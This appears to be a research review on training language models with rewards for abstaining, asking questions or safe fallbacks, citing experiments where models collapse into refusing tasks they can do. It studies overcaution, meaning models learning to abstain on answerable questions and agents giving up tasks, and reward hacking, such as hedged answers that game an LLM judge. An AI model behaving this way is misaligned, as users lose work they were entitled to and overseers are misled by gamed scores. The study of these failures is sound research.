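Che and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from practically 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer.

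To find the cause, the researchers repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions. They kept the KL penalty on those questions and used the same random choices. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100% in all three runs, which is strong evidence that the losses on hard questions caused the model to abstain on easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the push from the reward on a test batch was zero and the push from the KL penalty was almost zero, as the analysis predicts.

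A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B differed in two ways. The model was more cautious at the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when allowed to abstain. It also recovered after collapsing. Its chance of answering fell to about 0.01% by step 10 and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps, but between about steps 6,300 and 7,900 the median returned to 100%. The average was only 65%, so the model was still refusing many easy questions.

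These experiments show that the collapse can happen in real models, but Che and colleagues chose the training questions so that answering would lose points on average. Both models come from the same family, and both answered short questions and used a special symbol to refuse. Che and colleagues haven't tested models that refuse in their own words. Their proofs also leave out some common features of training, such as limits on how far one update can move the model. The proofs don't fully cover networks that use the same parameters to answer and to decide whether to answer. The tested models are such networks, so the experiments support the theory somewhat beyond what the proofs establish.

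The theory doesn't predict that every reward for "I don't know" leads to collapse. Wei and colleagues trained models with a penalty of 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. Che and colleagues add that answering may have been the better choice on average with their training data.

### Rising skill against falling attempts

A model also gets better at tasks during training, which can raise its chance of success above the break-even probability before it stops trying. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when this happens. In its setup, a model can either give a verdict that no program checks, for a guaranteed *b* points, or make an attempt that a program can check, for *r* points if it succeeds. In one task, the model judges whether a piece of code is correct. It can say "correct", which no program checks, or say "buggy" and give an input on which the code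 fails.

A model that says "I don't know" gets the same reward whether or not it could have answered. Likewise, if nobody checks whether an agent needed to ask a question, an agent that ends the task by asking one gets the same reward either way.

When a GRPO group contains both kinds of response, training favours attempts on average if *pr* is greater than *b*, or *pr*/*b* > 1. This is the break-even rule in another form. Adding *L* points to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, so that a failure earns 0, a success earns *r* = 1 + *L* and asking earns *b* = *a* + *L*. For the invoice bug in its original version, *r* is 2 and *b* is 1, so the ratio is 0.6 with a 30% chance of success and 1.2 with a 60% chance. (This holds for the version of GRPO that Bottman and Oblomkov used, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

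If the ratio is below 1, attempts become rarer. But successful attempts still earn more than failed ones, so the model also gets better at the attempts it makes. The race in the paper's title is between these two changes. If the model's success rate passes *b*/*r* while attempts are still common, training begins to favour attempts again. If attempts disappear first, the model has none left to learn from.

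Bottman and Oblomkov tested it mainly on logic puzzles, in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. The model could claim without proof that the statement follows, or show that it doesn't by listing everything that does. At the start, 77% of its attempts to show that a statement doesn't follow were valid. In four runs with a ratio of 0.95, the success rate had to reach 81% for attempts to be worthwhile. The share of puzzles on which the model made an honest attempt fell to a low of between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps, when the success rate was 86–87%. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs recovered within 100 steps, and at 0.80 all runs collapsed.

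A control experiment tested whether the recovery depended on skill by entering attempts in a lottery. Each attempt earned *r* points with a 77% probability, whether or not it was valid. The average reward at the start was the same as in the ordinary runs, but the model gained nothing by getting better. All four lottery runs at a ratio of 0.95 collapsed to 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, on two versions of the puzzles, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine ordinary runs, five kept or regained their attempts, two ended in between and two collapsed. This is convincing evidence that rewarding real success saved the ordinary runs, at least on these puzzles.

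Bottman and Oblomkov also tried to predict the outcome in advance on a harder version of the puzzles, at a ratio of 0.92. Using their model of the race, they estimated that each ordinary run had a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three runs recovered, although they ended with honest attempts on 20–47% of the puzzles, compared with almost none in the lottery runs.

Even above a ratio of 1, attempts can fall at first, because the unchecked verdict is sometimes right. A model that learns to say "correct" about correct programs also becomes more likely to say it about buggy ones. At a ratio of 1.25, a code model identified 66% of buggy programs before training, none by step 30, and only 39% by step 100. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained it only on buggy programs, the early fall disappeared, but the model soon called every program buggy. They found that an update on one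 kind of item affected the other kind almost as strongly as it affected its own. This supports Che and colleagues' assumption that questions share a gate. An agent that practises on tasks where it should ask may similarly start asking on tasks it could do.

### Abstention in grade-school mathematics

The experiment closest to rewarding "I don't know" used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 100 steps with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model began with 70.1% accuracy on the problems it answered, so the critical penalty, at which answering and abstaining have the same average reward, was 2.34 points. They trained separate models with penalties below and above it:

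| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even probability | Share of new problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of the critical penalty) | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 (0.8 times) | 65% | 3% (one run) |
| 2.9 (1.25 times) | 75% | 6% (one run) |
| 9.4 (four times) | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At four times the critical penalty, the models abstained on every problem that the original model had solved in all eight sampled attempts. The chance of success on those problems was probably well above 90%, so a model following the break-even rule would have answered most of them. Accuracy on attempted problems rose during training, to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but the models stopped answering before it reached 90%.

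At 1.25 times the critical penalty, answering everything also lost points on average at the start, but this time accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps and the model kept answering. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in the runs with the lowest penalty, where the model almost never abstained, so skipping hard problems can't alone explain the gain. Bottman and Oblomkov ran no lottery control for abstention, so the evidence for the race is weaker here than on the logic puzzles.

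The models also departed from the break-even rule in the other direction. When the penalty was below the critical value, they answered most of the problems on which their chance of success was too low to justify answering. Training seems to have responded largely to average accuracy over all problems, leading the model to answer nearly everything or nearly nothing. The run at 1.25 times the critical penalty was a little more selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest.

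### When collapse happens and whether it reverses

For abstention, both analyses have the same threshold for collapse. Answering everything loses points on average when average accuracy is below *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the same as *pr*/*b* being below 1. Neither analysis predicts a lasting collapse above that threshold. Below it, Che and colleagues emphasize how the reward and the KL penalty lose their effect, while Bottman and Oblomkov emphasize how the model can improve enough to cross the threshold before it collapses.

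The main theorem by Che and colleagues keeps the model's accuracy fixed, but an extension allows it to change and compares how fast accuracy improves with how fast the model stops answering. In one simulation, average accuracy had to rise by 27 percentage points to prevent collapse, but it had risen by only half a point by the time the model had almost stopped answering. Their language-model experiments also began far too low, with average accuracy about 36 points below the threshold. The GSM8K run in which the model kept answering began less than 5 points below it. So improving accuracy can probably prevent collapse in a model that starts close to the threshold, but not in one that starts far below it.

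It is harder to say whether collapse reverses. Bottman and Oblomkov say their most severe collapses look permanent, but these runs lasted only 100 or 160 steps. Che and colleagues saw the 7B model recover after about 6,000 steps and the 1.5B model stay collapsed for 8,000. A step doesn't have the same effect in both setups, so we can't compare these numbers directly, but a short run can't show that a collapse is permanent. A developer might stop paying for training long before any recovery.

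GRPO's normalization adds some uncertainty about where the threshold is. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by the standard deviation would lower the threshold ratio on their logic puzzles from 1 to 0.77, which favours attempts, but they haven't tested this. A penalty chosen with the break-even formula may therefore not have its intended effect under standard GRPO.

### Agents that stop midway

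Neither Che and colleagues nor Bottman and Oblomkov trained an agent that could stop partway through a long task. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the closest experiment. It gives 1 point for success, 0 for an error and a reward in between for a safe fallback, such as undoing changes or handing the task to another model. The paper proves that the reward's effect on training shrinks toward zero as any outcome becomes almost certain. The proof covers whole sequences of actions, so it applies to agents as well as to single answers.

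In one test, a small network could either find its way through a maze or go to a safe square that was easy to reach. Every maze was solvable. When the safe square earned a reward of 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO soon trained the network to go there every time. RLOO did the same at every tested reward of 0.3 or more, while at 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square. RLOO also trained a language model to abstain on every mathematics problem in its training set when abstaining earned 0.4.

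Arora and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to play Minesweeper, in which each move can end the game by revealing a mine. The model got the fallback reward if it avoided the mines but didn't finish the board. With a fallback reward of 0.5, RLOO produced a model that never hit a mine or finished a game. A model trained without a fallback reward finished 67% of games and hit a mine in 17%. Under the same scoring, it would have earned about 0.75 points per game, compared with 0.5 for the collapsed model. A different training objective with the same fallback reward produced a model that finished 77% of games, so the reward alone didn't make collapse inevitable. But Minesweeper is a small game where the fallback is to play safe, and no one receives the unfinished work.

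The assumption that stopping is a separate action holds well for an agent that asks the user questions through a tool, if asking ends the task. Calling the tool is a more distinct choice than refusing in free text. If the agent has to continue after the answer and gets no separate credit for the question, asking has no guaranteed score and this kind of collapse doesn't happen.

A shared gate is also a plausible assumption, since the same network decides whether to ask on every task. Test results and error messages could help an agent tell hard tasks from easy ones, but in the simulations by Che and colleagues, even a strong signal wasn't enough when the gate had a limited range.

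Asking can earn an agent more on average than trying, depending on the tasks and the credit for asking. If success earns 1 point, failure earns 0 and a question earns 0.5, asking earns more whenever the agent succeeds on fewer than half of its tasks. Developers often train agents on tasks the agents mostly fail, because there is more to learn from them, so even with a moderate credit, an agent's success rate could be well below the break-even point.

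The most doubtful assumption is that the agent decides only once whether to stop and ask. An agent that has a 2% chance of asking at each of 50 steps will finish without asking only 36% of the time, so a small change in that chance can produce a large change over the whole task. The agent also gets less practice at the later steps, because it reaches them only when it hasn't already stopped. Both effects would make it harder for the agent's skill to rise faster than its attempts fall. But tests that reward partial progress could help the agent improve before it completes any tasks. Arora and colleagues didn't test coding agents or long tasks because doing so would have taken too much computing, so it is uncertain how often an agent would collapse into asking instead of attempting the task.

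## Training experiments that reward "I don't know"

Researchers have trained many language models with a guaranteed score for saying "I don't know". Some became usefully cautious, and others stopped answering altogether. All of these experiments concern abstaining on questions with known answers, rather than asking clarifying questions or handing over the task. Most use a ternary reward, which gives different scores to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

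### More caution at a small cost

Wei and colleagues had the most favourable results. They trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and gave them up to 50 web pages per question. The models reasoned step by step before answering or abstaining, and a larger language model judged the answers. The ternary reward used the values described earlier: 1, 0 and −1. They compared it with a binary reward that gave −1 to everything except a correct answer, so abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer.

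| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 49.0% | 12.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary reward | 53.7% | 1.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary reward | 50.4% | 32.3% | 17.3% |

After training with the ternary reward, Meta's Llama model gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as before, and more correct ones. Compared with the binary version, it gave 3.7 fewer correct answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. This suggests that the binary version was right on only about 15% of the questions the ternary version skipped, though the estimate is rough because the two versions don't succeed on exactly the same questions. The break-even probability is 50% under the ternary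 reward, so the model was mostly right to skip those questions.

The Llama model's caution also carried over sensibly to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, where it abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Wei and colleagues compared it with a model trained using R-Tuning, an older method that fine-tunes on examples of when to be unsure. That model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right.

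Wei and colleagues also emphasize a set of difficult questions on which the Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. This is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks, because a model that always abstained would have done even better on these questions, which almost no method answered correctly.

In one variation, a simple rule-based check replaced the language model as judge, and the trained model abstained on 96.4% of questions and answered the other 3.6% wrong. Wei and colleagues say the language model judge gave better feedback because it could recognize partly correct answers and subtler errors. Under the break-even rule, the rule-based check could have caused the abstentions by rejecting correct answers because of their wording. That would lower the model's measured success rate and could make abstaining the better choice even on questions it can answer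 correctly. A coding agent would have the same problem if its tests rejected working patches.

### Groups that contain no correct answer

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same ternary reward on the same two models and got much worse results. It trained them on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, without any web pages. The models answered in at most 64 tokens and didn't reason first. Its binary reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

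| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

Both models gave fewer correct answers after ternary training than before any training. To find out why, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question and sorted these groups of eight by the kinds of responses they contained. They set aside groups that can't teach a model whether to abstain, such as those with no abstentions. Most of the remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

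When a group contains no correct answer, nothing in it makes correct answers more likely. Training on it favours abstaining whenever an abstention earns more than a wrong answer, because the abstentions then score above the group's average.

This may be appropriate, because a model that rarely gets a question right should abstain on it under this scoring. But all eight responses in a group can be wrong even when the model is sometimes able to answer correctly. If each response has a 10% chance of being correct, this will happen in 43% of groups. Training may also make the model abstain on other questions, as in the theory of collapse described earlier. Some of the questions it abstains on may be ones it could have learned to answer, since binary training raised Llama's share of correct answers by almost 18 percentage points.

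In Gao and colleagues' runs with 64 questions per batch, the ternary reward soon led the model to abstain every time, which they call an "abstention trap". All eight responses in each group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. With 128 or 256 questions per batch, accuracy still fell early in training, but the model kept answering some questions. Small batches can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues also used batches of 64.

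The ternary models in the table did well under their own scoring rule. Llama earned 23.4 points per 100 questions, compared with 12.6 for the binary version, and Qwen earned 6.8, compared with −26.0. The binary Llama model probably got about 40% of the questions that the ternary version skipped right, so skipping all of them was better than answering all of them. But an average of 40% could easily include many questions on which the binary model's chance of being right was above 50%. The Llama model trained on CRAG was more selective, since the corresponding figure was only 15%.

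The extra caution also spread to tasks outside the training data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the ternary reward raised Llama's abstentions from 2.1% to 28.1% and lowered its correct answers from 64.3% to 53.4%. On GSM8K, however, Llama abstained on only 3.0% of problems and did slightly better than before.

Gao and colleagues noticed another way to get the safe score. When a language model judged whether each response was correct, wrong or an abstention, the trained model learned to be ambiguous. It could guess while expressing doubt, so the judge might count a right guess as correct and a wrong one as an abstention. The researchers therefore counted every response containing a phrase like "I don't know" as an abstention. An agent could similarly submit a doubtful patch along with a question if it would receive the better of the two scores.

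### Varying the reward for abstaining

If training followed the break-even rule, a developer could choose how often a model abstains by changing the reward for abstaining. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found very little control of this kind. Besides the abrupt drop between rewards of −1 and −0.9, it reports how often models answered at three higher rewards. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with a separate model for each reward and dataset:

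| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | NaturalQuestions answered | PopQA answered | TriviaQA answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

Coverage, the share of questions answered, differed by about 50 percentage points between datasets, but tripling the break-even probability changed it by less than 5. On PopQA, the model answered slightly more questions when abstaining earned a higher reward. Two other models behaved similarly on the same datasets. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than 5 points.

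GRPO's normalization probably explains much of this. With it, the size of the abstention reward matters only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In a group of eight with one correct answer, six wrong answers and one abstention, an abstention reward of −0.5 is 0.19 above the group's average reward, and an abstention reward of 0.5 is 1.06 above it. This experiment used groups of only five, which are less likely to contain all three kinds of response.

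Wei and colleagues also used GRPO but found a steadier response. Their Llama model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions at the same three rewards. Correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. So normalization doesn't always remove the effect of the reward.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found both a gradual change and an abrupt one in the same experiment. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" to the four possible answers. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers:

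| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, IBM's Granite model got 46.8% of the questions right and the Qwen model got 67.5%. Granite started to abstain on most questions when the break-even probability rose from 37.5% to 50%, which is above its accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above the break-even probability at every reward, though only slightly at the last one. This fits the theoretical prediction that collapse becomes possible once answering everything earns less than abstaining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table could be chance,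 but the difference between 16% and 78% is far too large for that.

Jha and colleagues then tried MATH, which has harder mathematics problems without answer options. At the start, Granite answered "I don't know" on about 0.03% of problems. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention, so training would rarely have one to reinforce. With an abstention reward of −0.25, the model never learned to abstain, while its correct answers rose from 46% to 66%.

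To get around this, they first fine-tuned the model on examples that said "I don't know", a kind of warm start. In one version, these examples used the problems the original model had got wrong. Abstentions then rose fairly smoothly with the reward for abstaining: 5.4% at −0.95, 12.4% at −0.75, 44.4% at −0.5, 81.2% at −0.25 and 96.1% at 0. At the lowest reward, about 27% of the model's answers were correct. The increase was sharpest around −0.5, about where the theory would put it, because the break-even probability there is 25%, close to that accuracy.

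The warm start also seems to have made the model worse at mathematics, since the model trained without one got 66% right. That made abstaining more attractive at every reward. On the medical questions, the same kind of warm start reduced abstention instead. Granite abstained on only 4–8% of questions at rewards from −0.5 to 0.1, compared with 78% at a reward of 0 without the warm start. Jha and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning taught the model to abstain so much that it couldn't recover, which could explain the mathematics results but not these medical ones.

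### Varying the penalty for wrong answers

A developer can also leave the abstention reward at 0 and change the penalty for errors. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, did this with Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to work out from their statements which of five to seven people were knights. The results include some approximate values:

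| Penalty | Break-even probability | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% | almost 0% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 77.5% | 19.5% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 66% | 33% | under 1% |
| 10 | 91% | about 60% | about 40% | under 1% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Models trained with higher penalties were more cautious, up to a penalty of 10, and they abstained selectively. With a penalty of 1, the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. Giving up about 6 correct answers per 100 puzzles to avoid 13 wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good.

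With a penalty of 10, the model came close to collapse. Around step 80 of 312, it abstained on about 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300, this had fallen to roughly 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of the harder ones. The training had no KL penalty to explain this recovery, and improving skill is a more likely cause. At the start, about 40% of responses ran past the length limit and lost one and a half times the penalty, but within 100 steps almost none did. The model was getting better at finishing its answers around the time it was abstaining too much. This resembles the race between rising skill and falling attempts that Bottman and Oblomkov describe.

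The model trained with a penalty of 20 never recovered and abstained every time, although it could have done better. Mohamadi and colleagues scored all their models at every penalty. At a penalty of 20, the model trained with a penalty of 5 earned an average of 0.547 points per puzzle, the one trained with 10 earned 0.559, and the one trained with 20 earned 0. All the models started from the same network and trained on the same puzzles, so training with a penalty of 20 kept the model from learning a policy that would have earned far more at that penalty.

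### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A single model might be able to learn several levels of caution if the prompt specified which one to use. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. Each training prompt stated a threshold *t* of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90. A correct answer earned 1 − *t* points, a wrong one lost *t* points and an abstention earned 0, so answering had a better expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct was above *t*. The researchers then tested the model at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which it hadn't seen in training.

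The experiment had four versions of the training, with three runs each. One version varied the threshold in the prompt but always used 0.75 in the reward, to test whether matching the reward to the instructions helped the model. The comparisons did not establish a consistent gain for any version. Each run used only 504 questions and about 12,000 responses, so a longer run might have worked better, but the experiment gives no evidence that stating the threshold solves the problem.

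Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate component to decide which answers to show. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, this component raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. It transferred poorly to NaturalQuestions, where it still scored worse than a system that always abstained.

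### Why the results differ

Three of these studies used the same two models and the same ternary reward, and tested the models on NaturalQuestions without web pages. Wei and colleagues trained the models on CRAG with reasoning, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* trained them on NaturalQuestions with reasoning, and Gao and colleagues trained them on NaturalQuestions without reasoning.

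| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG, with reasoning | 43.8% | 25.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NaturalQuestions, with reasoning | 51.4% | 22.5% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NaturalQuestions, no reasoning | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG, with reasoning | 23.5% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NaturalQuestions, with reasoning | 30.1% | 49.4% | 20.5% |
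| Qwen2.5-7B | NaturalQuestions, no reasoning | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

The abstention rates with reasoning are within 3 points of each other for each model, and they are about 30 points higher without it. A model that reasons first can try to recall the relevant facts before it answers or abstains, which may help it distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. This comparison isn't controlled, though, because the NaturalQuestions run with reasoning also used smaller groups and trained on its 10,000 questions eight times, while Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions once. The KL penalty can't explain the difference, because its weight was 0.001 in all three studies.

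Starting accuracy explains more of the pattern across the other studies, with low accuracy making heavy abstention more likely but not certain. Granite abstained on most medical questions once the break-even probability passed its accuracy, while the more accurate Qwen3-4B changed gradually. Before training, Llama was correct on 53% of the CRAG questions it answered with web pages. Without reasoning or web pages, it was correct on 41% of the NaturalQuestions it answered, which is below the 50% needed to break even. But Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning also started well below 50% on NaturalQuestions, and it still answered about half of the questions after training.

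The training method probably also matters. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a penalty of 10 had a different effect from a penalty of 1. That may be why they could adjust the model's caution over a wide range. Their model could also get much better at the puzzles with practice, whereas practice is less likely to teach a model an obscure fact it has never seen. No study has varied the method, the task and the starting accuracy separately, and most of these results come from a single run per setting.

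### From abstaining to asking

These experiments isolate the effect of a safe score, so they apply most directly to an agent that earns a fixed credit for ending its task with a question. They suggest that this incentive can be strong enough to make the agent give up tasks it could do. They provide much less evidence about cases where the agent asks a clarifying question and then continues the task.

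The experiments also can't measure what help is worth, because nobody answers the questions a model skips. Suppose a person answered the 54 of every 100 questions skipped by the ternary Llama model that Gao and colleagues trained, and got 95% of them right. Together, the person and the model would get about 86 of every 100 questions right, compared with 56 for the binary model alone. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one is worth nothing and the time the person spends on each answer is worth 0.1 points, the pair scores about 80 points and the abstentions are worthwhile. If that time is worth 0.6 points, the pair scores 54, which is less than the binary model scores alone. Whether the same abstention rate is good or bad can therefore depend on the value of the person's time, which the training reward left out.

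Mohamadi and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when a person declines to take over. They took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and, whenever it abstained, gave it the same puzzle again, up to 64 times in total. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model therefore solved about four in five of the puzzles it had first skipped, without new information or help. A person who took over after the first "I don't know" would mostly have done work that the model could do itself.

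## Training experiments that reward questions and calls for help

Fewer experiments have rewarded or penalized a model for asking a question or calling a helper than for saying "I don't know". In most of them, the model carries on with the task after asking, whereas a model that says "I don't know" stops there. To detect avoidance, researchers have to include tasks the model could do alone and record how often it asks for help with them. Some experiments do this, but those that give the largest rewards for questions don't.

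### Rewards for questions on tasks that always need them

Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask clarifying questions with the rewards described earlier: 0.3 points for a question that identifies a gap, −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps found. For a task with four gaps, the totals are:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks four questions that each identify a gap, and the code works | 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 |
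| Asks the same four questions, and the code fails | 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 |
| Asks the same four questions and ten irrelevant ones | 1.2 − 1 + 1 = 1.2 |
| Identifies two of the gaps | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
| Asks nothing, whether or not the code works | 0 |

An agent that asked four good questions and then wrote no code would also earn 2.2 points. The penalty for an irrelevant question is small, at 0.1 points. Identifying a new gap is worth 0.55 points in all, including the 0.25 it adds to the final reward, so a question has a positive expected reward if its chance of identifying a gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. An agent that asked five useless questions for every useful one would still gain reward overall.

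Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, separately for database queries and for software, each time training it on 120 tasks and testing it on 30 others. Their main measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's questions that identify a gap and the share of the gaps that it identifies. In a post about the benchmark, they report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. They also say that pass rates rose "in lockstep", but they show those gains only in a chart. With 30 test tasks, one more success raises the pass rate by more than 3 points, so small gains would mean little.

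Pass rates rose even though nothing rewarded working code, which suggests that the model didn't become a careless programmer as it learned to ask better questions. One reason is probably that Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if leading models passed it at most 5% of the time without the question tool. Selecting tasks this way almost guarantees that better questions give a model a better chance of success.

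The skill also carried over between domains. A model trained only on database tasks asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognize uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The rise in the share of useful questions supports this, because asking more often wouldn't by itself raise that share. However, every task in both sets had between three and five gaps. The model had some reason to stop asking once it had found them all, but it was never given a task that needed no questions. A model that had learned to assume something is always missing would do well on this test, but could ask needless questions on a complete task. Trinh and colleagues could check for this by counting the trained model's questions on the complete versions of the same tasks, which they already used to measure existing models.

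*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) went further in rewarding the act of asking. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 25,000 synthetic dialogues about bookings, each with an ambiguity that only the user could resolve. The model received 1 point for reasoning and then asking a clarifying question in the required format, plus a score from a language model that judged the question's relevance, clarity and usefulness. A response without a question could get only part of the format point, so asking always scored better than not asking in training.

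After training with this reward, the agent's success rate at completing bookings for a simulated user rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and its average dialogue fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. An agent that stalled would have failed or used more turns, so these results are evidence against severe avoidance, but they don't show how many of the questions were unnecessary. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for needless questions and might encourage reward hacking in other settings.

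When Deng and colleagues rewarded a judge's score, they found a slight loss on a type of task that was missing from the training data, whereas Acikgoz and colleagues tested their agent on the same kind of dialogue it had trained on. Acikgoz and colleagues also got almost the same success rate, 45.7%, from a method that uses no judge and learns from pairs of successful and failed dialogues. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on dialogues in which a question helped, rather than from the particular reward.

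### Rewards for naming what is missing

An agent facing real tasks has to decide whether anything is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems of which about 70% were answerable and 30% were unanswerable because information was missing or contradictory. The model could say "I don't know" and explain what was missing. Nobody then supplied the missing information, so this was an abstention, although the explanation could form the basis of a terminal question.

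| Response | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | not possible | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

(A correctly formatted response of any kind earns a further point, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart and gives every problem a 30% chance of being unanswerable. Even if it always finds the right explanation when there is one, abstaining earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points on average. Answering never earns less than 0, so the model should never abstain, however poor it is at answering.

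More generally, let *u* be the chance that the problem is unanswerable and *p* the chance of answering correctly if it isn't. A model that always finds the right explanation should abstain when

*u* > (1 + *p*)/(2 + *p*).

The threshold is 50% when *p* is 0, 60% when it is 0.5 and 67% when it is 1. A model that never finds the right explanation needs to be more certain, with thresholds of 77%, 83% and 87% for the same values of *p*. So under this rule, difficulty alone is not a reason to abstain. A ternary reward, by contrast, makes "I don't know" the best response to any problem the model will probably get wrong.

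Liang and colleagues tested several versions on about 2,900 problems. All the trained versions in this table combine fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, except where it says otherwise:

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
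| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| False abstention scores −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| False abstention scores −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| False abstention scores 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

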